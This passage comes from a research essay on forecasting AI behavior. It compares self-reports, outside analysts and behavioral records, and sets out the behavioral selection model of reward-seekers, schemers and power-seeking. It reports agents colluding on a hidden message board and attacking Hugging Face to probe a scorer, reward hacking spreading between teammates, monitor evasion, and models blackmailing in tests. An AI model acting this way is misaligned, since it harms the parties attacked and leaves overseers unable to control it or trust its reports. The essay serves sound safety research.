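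Another dataset consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. These conversations look quite unlike the test, because the model itself is never tempted and uses no tools. Training on them lowered the rate on the test as much as the largest set of test-like examples had, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. The rate was 19 percent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

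Similarity alone does not easily explain these results, since the examples closest to the test would be expected to help most. A persona forecaster can explain them, because many kinds of character might pass up a chance to blackmail someone, while careful ethical reasoning suggests a good character. But this explanation is easier to give after seeing the results than before. A forecaster who reasoned only that "an assistant who refuses to blackmail people is decent" would have expected the first dataset to improve the audit results.

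Other findings in the same work support the persona account more directly. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think it read the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in fiction. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers also tried a kind of reverse inoculation, in which a prompt telling the model to stop at nothing came before examples of good behavior. Training with the prompt reduced misbehavior more than training on the same examples without it. Good behavior despite such a prompt is stronger evidence of a good character, but it is also more surprising, so Tan and colleagues' explanation fits equally well.

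Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training still often generalized poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The note sets out a research agenda and doesn't report an experiment, but Lindsey works with models much more capable than the ones in most of these studies.

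The standard researchers apply may partly explain why a bad character spreads from a few thousand lines of code while a good one has to be taught context by context. When 8.7 percent of a model's answers to a bored angler are misaligned, researchers say the bad behavior has spread, though more than nine answers in ten are fine. If the model had been trained to be good, the same misalignment rate would count as a failure to generalize. Forecasters do better to predict a rate for a stated kind of prompt, because "Will it generalize?" is too vague to score.

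## Forecasting contests between self-reports, outside analysts and behavioral records

The easiest way to estimate how often a model will behave a certain way on a given kind of prompt is to ask it. A company could ask its refund agent how often it would give in to an angry customer, instead of testing it. Such self-reports would be useful if they contained information that an outsider could get only by measuring the model's behavior. Researchers have compared them with outsiders' forecasts and with records of behavior.

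### Nine evaluations and fifteen methods

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the broadest of these contests in *Strangers to Themselves*. They divided each of nine tests of model behavior into conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, a model answers exam questions, and the user then insists that a correct answer is wrong. Each exam subject is a condition, and its rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer. The twelve entries came from six companies. Six entries were small or mid-size models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

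Blandfort and Pawar tested fifteen methods of predicting how the rates would vary across conditions by correlating each method's predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means they are unrelated. They chose the settings for each method on one set of conditions, wrote down what they expected, and then scored the methods once on conditions they had set aside.

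Measured rates contain sampling error. A rate of 30 percent measured on 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that sampling error allowed, for each model on each test. They left out 15 of the 108 combinations of model and test, six because the measurements were too noisy and nine because the model never misbehaved in any test condition, so there was no variation to predict.

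The table shows the average results for eleven of the methods.

| Information used | Source of the forecast | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI assistants in general | 0.16 |
| Two values in conflict | The model, on which it would put first | 0.09 |
| Descriptions of two situations | The model, on where it would be likelier to act | 0.22 |
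| The model's rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| New scenarios resembling the test | The model's observed behavior in them | 0.14 |
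| Other models' rates in the same conditions | Their average | 0.53 |

A correlation of 0.53 accounts for about 28 percent of the variation in the rates, and one of 0.24 for about 6 percent, while the model's plain self-report accounts for almost none.

The average of the other models easily gives the best forecasts, but it uses their measured behavior on the same test items. A company can use it to estimate how a new model will probably do on a test that other models have taken, but not to forecast behavior in a situation nobody has measured, which is where the company most needs a forecast. Blandfort and Pawar use the average to separate behavior that models share from behavior specific to one model, not as a standard that self-reports have to meet.

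### Results on each test

The averages hide large differences between the tests.

| Test | Self-report | Exact items, about itself | Analyst with its record | Similar scenarios | Other models' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing wrong answers for points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.48 | −0.15 | 0.89 |
| Knowledge questions | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
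| Sycophancy | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Handing a customer to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Demographic bias | −0.11 | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Agentic misalignment | 0.19 | 0.18 | none | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Breaking airline policy | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

The other models' average does best where models behave alike. Most models find the same exam subjects hard, so only about 4 percent of the predictable variation on the knowledge questions is specific to one model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this share as

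1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation with the other models' average and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the share is 1 − 0.44, or 56 percent.

In the airline test, which comes closest to the work of a refund agent, the share is about 97 percent. The model acts as a customer service agent with a policy of about 1,300 words and tools that can change bookings. A simulated customer keeps pressing for something the policy forbids, and nothing in the software stops the agent from giving in. The other models' average scored −0.09, and no other method scored above 0.24.

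That negative figure doesn't mean that a model breaks the rules where others keep them, because each model had only seven test conditions, which gives a single correlation a standard error of about 0.4, and all the models faced the same seven tasks. On the conditions used for choosing settings, the same average scored 0.32. The safer conclusion is that nobody in this contest could reliably predict which requests would make a particular agent break the airline's policy.

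The results were different for agentic misalignment, a test in which models get the chance to blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die. The best method was to watch the model in similar situations. A second model wrote scenarios from a short description of the test, the model under test played them, and a third model judged what it did. The observed rates had a correlation of 0.56 with the rates in the actual test across the seven entries that Blandfort and Pawar could score, compared with 0.30 for the other models' average.

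Similarity of format was a poor guide to which scenarios would bring out the same behavior as the test. The correlation fell to 0.27 when the model that wrote the scenarios also saw the exact test prompts. That model copied the format, an inbox full of emails, but usually left out the pressure that led models to misbehave. Some models let the person die in up to 85 percent of runs of the original lethal scenario, but models behaved well in nearly every run of its copies. The scenarios based only on the short description looked less like the test but kept its central dilemma.

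### Policy, persona and intentional forecasts in the contest

Sorting Blandfort and Pawar's methods into policy, persona and intentional forecasts is an interpretation, because their study was not designed to compare the three kinds of description. The other models' average, the analyst with a record and the similar scenarios resemble policy descriptions because they are based on measured rates. The analyst fits this category less well, because it can also reason about what kind of model would produce such a record.

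The question about AI assistants in general resembles a persona description, since the answer has to come from an idea of how that kind of character behaves. A model's answer about itself is probably much like a persona description in the first person. The method closest to an intentional forecast, asking which of two conflicting values the model would put first, scored only 0.09.

This comparison is unfair to the intentional description. The model supplied its own account of its values, so the method fails if that account is wrong, even if an accurate one would predict its behavior well. Utilities fitted to a model's choices avoid that problem, but they failed to predict how hard models work. The policy methods also had measurements to work with, which the questions based on a short description lacked. If nobody has measured the new situation in any model, the remaining methods are to ask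 an analyst who has the model's record in other situations, ask a general question about AI assistants, or use similar scenarios. Their average correlations range from 0.14 to 0.28.

### Whether a model's answers are about itself

If a model's self-predictions reflected its own tendencies, they should match its behavior better than they match the behavior of other models. Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's predictions from the exact items with the behavior of every model in the contest. The predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior. The average of other models' self-predictions predicted a model's behavior better than its own did.

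Models had no advantage when predicting from their own records either. The outside analyst did better with the same record, but it may have been a better forecaster. To rule that out, Blandfort and Pawar had six of the models read one another's records as well as their own. The correlation was 0.24 when a model predicted itself and 0.25 when it predicted another.

When a question asks a model about "you" instead of AI agents in general, the main effect is a more flattering answer. Working from a short description, models gave estimates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on the six tests where a high rate is bad. They gave themselves higher estimates on the knowledge questions, where a high rate is good. Asking about AI agents in general removes some of this flattery but can overcorrect. When models estimated how often agents choose wrong answers to earn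 points, their general estimate was 31 points too high, while their estimates for themselves were only 2 points too low.

Correlation measures only whether the predictions rise and fall with the rates, so it doesn't penalize such errors, but log loss does. On the test of tool misuse, all twelve entries said they would never do it. Three never did in the test conditions, but the other nine misused tools about 42 percent of the time on average. For those nine, a forecaster who believed the denials but allowed a 1 percent chance of misuse would have had a log loss of 2.80 bits per case, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 50 percent.

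Blandfort and Pawar had to leave out some combinations, including the three truthful denials, which makes self-reports look slightly worse than they are. But a truthful denial is useful to a forecaster only if models that misbehave answer differently, and on this test those models gave denials too.

The advantage of asking about a typical assistant depends partly on wording. When Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the description of the situation without the word "you", models did equally badly whether the final question was about themselves (0.07) or a typical assistant (0.06). With the original wording, models seem to answer "would you" with a statement of principle, such as "I would not", and the general question with an estimate of frequency.

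More capable models were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior from a short description. The difference between the larger and smaller models was 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text, and that nothing in their training rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies. This explanation fits the persona selection model, but a forecaster can't use even a good general description of the Assistant to predict how one company's model differs from another's.

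### Questionnaires

The correlations in that contest compare one model's behavior across conditions. A buyer choosing between models instead needs to know whether the model that calls itself the most cautious really is. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) addressed this question with a questionnaire about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Earlier studies had used human personality tests, which may not describe how language models differ. Twenty-five models answered 300 items 30 times each, and 151 people rated samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests.

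The models described themselves very consistently, but their descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. The correlation for caution was −0.14, although people saw clear and stable differences in how cautious the models were. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity was the exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though with only 25 models the interval around that figure includes zero. The models' descriptions of their verbosity also did not predict how many words they wrote.

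Contreras also had other language models rate the samples. For a broad trait of helpful engagement, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with these ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. A developer who used one model to check another's self-description could therefore conclude that it was accurate when people would disagree. Some researchers have stopped relying on stated preferences for such reasons. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a recent shift toward recording what models choose in detailed scenarios.

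### Training a model to predict itself

Some evidence favors self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations and trained a second on records of the first one's behavior. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts this result with a study by Song and colleagues and concludes that the evidence is mixed. In that study, models' judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

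The dispute is partly about what counts as a fair comparison. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with access to its own internal state should beat another model that has the same outside information. It applied this standard to a simple task, in which models had to say whether a sentence was generated at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. According to Babu and colleagues, the models failed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a further objection. Models predict other models better the more similar they are, and every model is most similar to itself, so on this view a model could predict itself well without observing its own workings.

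A forecaster can use a model's self-predictions without knowing why they are accurate, as long as they are accurate for the behavior in question. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training on four models and found that its benefits were sharply limited. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting features of its next answer, such as the second word, from 45.8 to 73.6 percent. But the average correlation between the model's self-reports and its behavior on their tests rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a network computes its next answer whenever it reads a prompt, so training only has to teach it to report the result, but that no single prompt makes it compute how often it misbehaves across many situations.

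The researchers also trained models directly on the models' own measured rates. This improved the models' predictions on the kind of question they were trained on, but it also changed their behavior, so a model could partly be describing how it behaved before the training.

### Forecasters trained on a model's reasoning

Outside analysts can also improve with training. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained networks to forecast a reasoning model's behavior from a single example of its written reasoning. The networks estimated how likely the model was to give the same answer if it ran again and, in a separate task, how much removing each part of the question would change the answer. The researchers obtained the correct values by running the model ten times on each version of a question.

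The trained forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning as ordinary text, and they used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A reader who takes the reasoning at face value can go wrong because the reasoning often omits what influenced the model. A trained forecaster can use even inaccurate reasoning, because it needs only a statistical connection between the text and later behavior.

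This policy method worked well only when the researchers started from a copy of the target model's own network and retrained all of it. A copy of the model may therefore contain useful information about the model's behavior that it doesn't give when asked. The forecasts are also narrow, covering only the same question or a shortened version of it. A forecaster trained on two sets of problems needed some further training before it worked on a third.

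### Self-descriptions as instructions for another model

If a self-description captures a model's character, another model that follows it should make the same choices. The Quine Test by Babu and colleagues found that this held for characters the researchers had assigned but not for the models' own. The researchers assigned characters using three short policies: a cautious "guardian" that deferred to human oversight, a "pioneer" that favored autonomy and risk, and a "ledger" that cared only about total welfare.

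Descriptions of assigned characters raised agreement by 0.185 on the 57 questions, while descriptions of native characters changed it by −0.010 on the same questions (95 percent interval −0.040 to 0.019). Without any description, agreement was about 0.68 for assigned characters and 0.86 for native ones, so the assigned characters had more room for improvement. That can't fully explain the difference, because a list of the native model's actual answers did raise agreement.

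The native descriptions changed the behavior of the models that read them, but mostly in ways unrelated to the author's. In 15 of 20 pairs, the reader's choices ended up farther from the author's than before. An observer asked which of two possible authors a reader had moved toward more would have picked the right one in 46 of 96 cases, about as often as by guessing. Even when a model read its own description, its agreement with its earlier choices fell from 0.979 to 0.918, while a text about ocean currents lowered it only to 0.954.

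It made little difference who wrote the description. Babu and colleagues gave a model's answers to 90 other questions either to that model or to a different one, and asked it to describe whoever had given them. Other models that read the description agreed with the original model at 0.747 when it had described itself and at 0.739 when a different model had described it. Both figures are well below the agreement without any description, partly because models had answered those 90 questions inconsistently.

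Lists of past answers also did badly at first, because each line put the chosen option first and readers learned to pick whatever came first. They did so 62.7 percent of the time, up from 49.5 percent. When the researchers randomized the order and used more stable questions, a list of 50 to 57 answers changed agreement by −0.008, which is indistinguishable from no effect. So a record of other choices failed here as a policy description, although records of other conditions helped the analyst in Blandfort and Pawar's contest. One likely reason is that the Quine Test's questions cover unrelated matters, from rounding figures to foreign aid, and the researchers favored questions on which models disagree.

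These results are evidence against using a model's account of its character to predict its behavior. A persona could still be present in the network even if the model describes it badly. All the choices were between two short options, so the test didn't measure tone or behavior on long tasks.

### How far the effects of persona prompts carry

Developers often assign a character through the prompt, and would like to know in advance what it will change. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured the effects of 57 attributes, including age, risk tolerance and religious belief, on choices between two answers, A and B. For each question they changed one attribute and recorded the change in the log odds of answer A:

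effect = ln(p_A / p_B) with one value − ln(p_A / p_B) with the other.

They did this in seven pairs of small open models, each a base model and its post-trained version, and looked for a rule that predicts the effects after post-training from the effects in the base model. The simplest rule multiplies every effect by the same number. A more detailed rule uses a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of question. Suppose a risk-tolerant persona raises the base model's log odds of taking a gamble by 0.5 compared with a cautious one, and the multiplier for risk tolerance is 2. The predicted effect after post-training is then 1.0, so if the post-trained model takes the gamble half the time with the cautious persona, it should take it 73 percent of the time with the risk-tolerant one.

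The single multiplier already accounted for 64 to 79 percent of the squared size of the effects. The researchers fitted the detailed rule on 181 questions and tested it on 45 new ones. It added 3.1 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 1.3 in Qwen2.5, and the improvement was less certain in the other models. These forecasts are limited because they require the base model's answers to the new questions.

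The detailed patterns transferred poorly from one model to another. Zhou and colleagues tried all 42 combinations, adjusting only the overall strength of the borrowed pattern for the new model. In 40 of them, the result was worse than using a single multiplier. Adding a second adjustable number removed most of the losses, but the typical gain was only 0.03 points. The straight line that relates a trained trait's rates in two subjects did work for most new models. It uses one overall rate per subject, which may be more alike across models than the finer pattern of which attribute matters for which question.

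Rewording the persona prompt did similar harm to the old pattern's predictions. In all six pairs tested, a pattern learned from the new wording predicted better than the old pattern with its strength adjusted. Other changes did less harm. When only the examples in the prompt changed, the old pattern still beat a single multiplier in four of the six pairs. The researchers also found that comparing two patterns directly can mislead. Old and new multipliers had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99, but most of this came from their shared average. Without that average, the similarity fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

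With 64 questions per attribute, relearned patterns typically predicted better than old ones, but relearning them took about 36,700 prompts for each pair of models. An effect measured with a short prompt may also nearly vanish in a long one. When the researchers put a single trait into a full personal profile, the base models showed only 2 to 10 percent of the effect that the trait had on its own.

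## Incidents in real systems, and forecasts from training incentives

The forecasts in those contests were based on what models had said or done. A forecaster can also start from an agent's training, ask which motives that training would have favored, and predict what an agent with those motives would do elsewhere. Several incidents in 2026 make it possible to compare this approach with forecasts based on records, goals and characters.

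### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, define "cognitive patterns" as any computations inside an AI that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to highly rewarded actions, so these patterns tend to gain influence during training.

Some of these patterns are motivations. An AI has a motivation for X if part of it favors whatever actions it believes will lead to X. X can be as broad as long-term power or as narrow as closing every bracket in a program. Mallen and Shlegeris, like Dennett, use such descriptions to predict behavior and don't claim that the network contains matching structures. They acknowledge that their definition, like a reward function that rewards whatever the policy does, can fit any behavior.

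The forecaster first asks how strongly training would select for each motivation, then considers everything else that makes it more or less likely to arise. Mallen and Shlegeris call these other considerations implicit priors, by analogy with Bayes' rule, and pre-training is an important one. Many current models probably never learn some kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never try them during training.

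### A coding agent with several possible motives

The main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that judges the code. The more reward the agent gets, the more the patterns behind its actions influence what it does in deployment. That influence has consequences of its own, such as power.

Suppose a task has ten tests, one of which is wrong, and the reward model gives up to 5 points. An agent that only wants to write correct code passes nine tests and gets 4 points from the reward model, for a total of 13. An agent can get 15 by also writing code to satisfy the wrong test and adding comments that the reward model likes. Several kinds of agent would do this:

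- A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that leads directly to selection. A reward-seeker wants reward, for example, while an influence-seeker wants to keep its influence in deployment.
- A schemer wants something that selection would make possible, such as long-term power.
- A kludge has a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing every test and pleasing the reward model, that together earn full reward.

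Their behavior in training is the same, just as "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behavior in CoinRun. It can differ in an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an agent a high reward for doing something harmful, or when the agent gets a chance to take power.

| Motive | Training reward | Honest test | Unwatched chance to take power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 15 | Accepts | Takes it if that raises its current reward |
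| Influence in deployment | 15 | Declines, to stay in use | Takes it if that secures its influence |
| A long-term goal | 15 | Probably declines, to stay in use | Takes it |
| A patchwork of habits | 15 | Depends on the habits | Depends on the habits |
| Correct code, as intended | 13 | Declines | Leaves it alone |

Forecasters have to use implicit priors to choose between these motives, and the priors point in different directions. Many different long-term goals would turn an agent into a schemer, which makes schemers more likely. But a reward-seeker needs less reasoning, because it doesn't have to work out that reward serves some further goal. Habits need even less reasoning, but they may fail in an unfamiliar training task where a more general motive would still earn reward. None of these arguments is quantified, so forecasters still have to guess the odds.

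Forecasting from training incentives infers an agent's goals from how it was trained, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers them from its behavior. Neither kind of evidence is enough to identify the goals, but training gives a shorter list of candidates and reasons for each.

The behavioral selection model and persona descriptions also lead to different predictions about which behaviors occur together. In human writing, people who cheat on tests often also lie, so someone forecasting from a persona will expect an agent that cheats to lie. Someone forecasting from selection will expect lying only if the same training rewarded it or if the motive behind the cheating also gives the agent a reason to lie.

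### What the behavioral selection model leaves out

In its basic form, the behavioral selection model assumes that developers train an agent once and then deploy it. In practice, they test the agent and change its training if they dislike the results. This removes motives that the tests reveal, but it may favor influence-seekers and schemers, which have a reason to pass. The order of events in training can also matter, because if early penalties stop an agent from trying a trick again, it won't discover that a subtler version would have earned more reward.

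One reader who recommended the essay objected that it doesn't cover reflection. An AI that thinks about what it wants may arrive at goals that its training rewards didn't select for. Mallen agreed in May 2026 that this was the most important omission, and that reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations. Mallen also expects AIs to change one another's motives during deployment through shared memory and messages, much as culture changes people's.

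### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Several motives can produce the same behavior in training, so researchers need experiments to tell them apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed its grader wanted. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

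They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewarded a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred ordinary loops. The other set said the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of compact loops when the grader prefers them − rate when the other authority does.

Rates of 80 and 30 percent give a gap of 50 percentage points. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap. Because both sets of documents discuss both styles, a positive gap is unlikely to result only from the model having read about compact loops.

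The gap tended to grow over the training run, but it stayed small when neither authority was the grader. The same method also affected honesty. In one test, a model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version's choice depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

This is better evidence for a motive than cheating is. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well if it thinks the grader rewards that. But the result comes from one training run of an older model, so it doesn't show how common the motive is in current agents.

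### The goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT used to offer a personality called Nerdy, whose prompt told the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures to the training for this personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage a nerdy style favored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

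The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. Its responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without it. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI found many examples containing them in GPT-5.5's training data, and describes a feedback loop in which developers train a model on answers that mention goblins more often because of earlier training.

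Before the training, a policy forecaster judging by similarity would have expected mentions of goblins under the Nerdy prompt and few elsewhere. Most did appear under that prompt, but the forecast would have missed their spread to other contexts. Once the increase was visible, extending the trend worked better. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and a forecaster who expected further increases in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would have been right both times.

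An intentional forecast depends on which goal the forecaster ascribes to the agent. If the goal is to please users, the agent has no obvious reason to mention goblins to all of them. If the goal is reward, the agent would mention goblins where it expected the reward to apply, which explains the habit under the Nerdy prompt but not its spread beyond that prompt.

Someone forecasting from personas could have expected a nerdy mentor to like goblins, but would probably have expected the ordinary Assistant to stay the same. The Persona Hierarchy Model allows for the liking to spread from the mentor persona to the Assistant, but Zhao and colleagues developed the model after this had happened.

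A forecaster using the behavioral selection model would have predicted the habit under the Nerdy prompt if they had known what the reward favored. OpenAI didn't know until it compared answers with and without the words, after the habit had spread. If it had made that comparison at the start of training, it could have predicted the habit. The spread to other prompts would still have been hard to predict, because it depends on how the network generalizes and on which answers developers reuse.

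### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

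The agents were taking a test of hacking skills in which some tasks were unintentionally impossible. They already had a way to get the answers, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up the check the agents expected, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

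The intentional description "they want a passing score" explains this behavior only when combined with the agents' false belief. A forecaster who assumed that the agents knew how the scorer worked would have expected them to submit their answers and stop. The belief has the kind of history that Dennett requires of a false belief, since the agents based it on a research paper about the test. But a forecaster would have had to know beforehand that the agents would draw that belief from the paper.

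A policy forecast would have relied on earlier cases of cheating. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes the typical case six months earlier as a single agent that edited its tests or opened a file of answers. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had cheated more in METR's pre-release tests than any other public model METR had evaluated. Anyone who knew of that result could have forecast cheating, but a cheating rate doesn't indicate that hundreds of agents will work together against another company.

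The description of the Assistant as honest and careful suggests that the agents would have reported the impossible tasks or given up. At least one agent did refuse to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious, according to the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong. But agents also volunteered for experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, and pressed others to do the same. A different description, "a loyal member of a team", fits this behavior well, but a forecaster would have had to choose it before the agents found each other.

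### Forecasts published before the break-in

Some published forecasts anticipated parts of the incident. In January 2026, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggested that developers might observe agents trying to take control of their reward signal, and that a reward-seeker might not care much about getting caught. In May, two months before the incident, Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* added that brazen attempts might come from agents trying to rescue a failing task, that current models seemed especially likely to misbehave on impossible tasks, and that bad motives could spread from one running copy of a model to others.

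The same essays predicted that fitness-seekers would be selfish. A reward-seeker cares only about its own reward, so it would readily inform on another copy, and copies might be less likely to collude. The agents in the July incident instead took risks for one another. The essays included the caveat that selfish agents could still find ways to cooperate, so the incident doesn't refute them. But a forecaster who relied on selfishness would have underestimated the probability of large-scale cooperation. The essays gave no probabilities for these outcomes, so nobody can calculate a log loss for them.

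Later experiments support the warning about spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When agents were given a new problem and no record of others' work, 70 percent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. A policy description based on agents working alone would therefore have greatly underestimated how often they cheat in a team.

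### What a case report can establish

METR's investigation shows that current agents can behave this way, but not how often they would. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6 percent of them. That percentage doesn't measure how many agents were willing to behave this way, because many of the others may never have found the board, and METR's transcripts came only from agents that used it.

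The evidence about motive is fairly good, because METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. Asking the agents afterward would probably have produced worse evidence, because the UK's AI Security Institute found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

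An account of a motive given after the event is not a forecast, even if it is correct. "They wanted to pass" explains why the agents studied the scorer, but it would have explained the theft of answers equally well. Cotra, one of the investigators, expected theft at first. A forecaster who had given theft a probability of 0.8 as the main motive and studying the scorer 0.1 would have incurred a loss of 3.3 bits, however well "they wanted to pass" fits the facts.

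Turning the explanation into a forecast requires applying it to a case whose outcome is still unknown. Anthropic took a step toward this after incidents involving its own models. It wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, and it added a test with a hacking task that has no permitted solution. METR has also proposed that investigators look for the specific training runs that reinforced such behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That search would test the behavioral selection model more directly than examining the agents' reasoning can.

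People also investigate incidents because they are striking, so a collection of case reports makes bad behavior look more common than it is. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2 percent of them, and severe overstatements of success in about the same share. A forecaster who, because of the events of July, gave monitor evasion a probability of 0.5 in every session would have a log loss of 1 bit per session, compared with an average of 0.14 bits for a forecast of 0.02.

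### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 percent

A test that gives every model the same tasks and publishes every result avoids this kind of selection. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish the job. For example, one agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

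OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. The table shows how four forecasts would have scored for the models with the lowest and highest rates.

| Forecast | Probability of cheating | Average loss, GPT-6.2 Astra | Average loss, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
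| It is a trustworthy assistant | 0.01 | 0.07 bits | 4.18 bits |
| It wants a high score by any means | 0.90 | 3.30 bits | 1.33 bits |
| No opinion | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Its own measured rate | 0.008 or 0.628 | 0.07 bits | 0.95 bits |

A general description of the Assistant gives the same forecast for every model. That forecast is as accurate as the measured rate for GPT-6.2 Astra but very inaccurate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The description "it wants a high score" is more accurate for Gemini 3.8 Flash but still worse than having no opinion, because more than a third of its runs involved no cheating.

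Although the measured rate has the advantage of being calculated from the same runs it predicts, it predicts Gemini 3.8 Flash's behavior only slightly better than a coin toss. The rate is an average over 25 scenarios, and a model that always cheated in 16 of them and never in the rest would have nearly the same average. If Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved this way, a forecaster who knew which scenarios led to cheating could predict almost every run.

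Earlier cheating rates poorly predicted how the models ranked in a later test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in AISI's hacking tests in July, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1 percent. In Gray Swan's later test, the best Anthropic models cheated in 4.1 percent of runs and four OpenAI models had lower rates, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). The reversal shows the risk of treating "Anthropic's models cheat less" as a lasting trait. It doesn't show that either test was wrong, because both the models and the tasks had changed.

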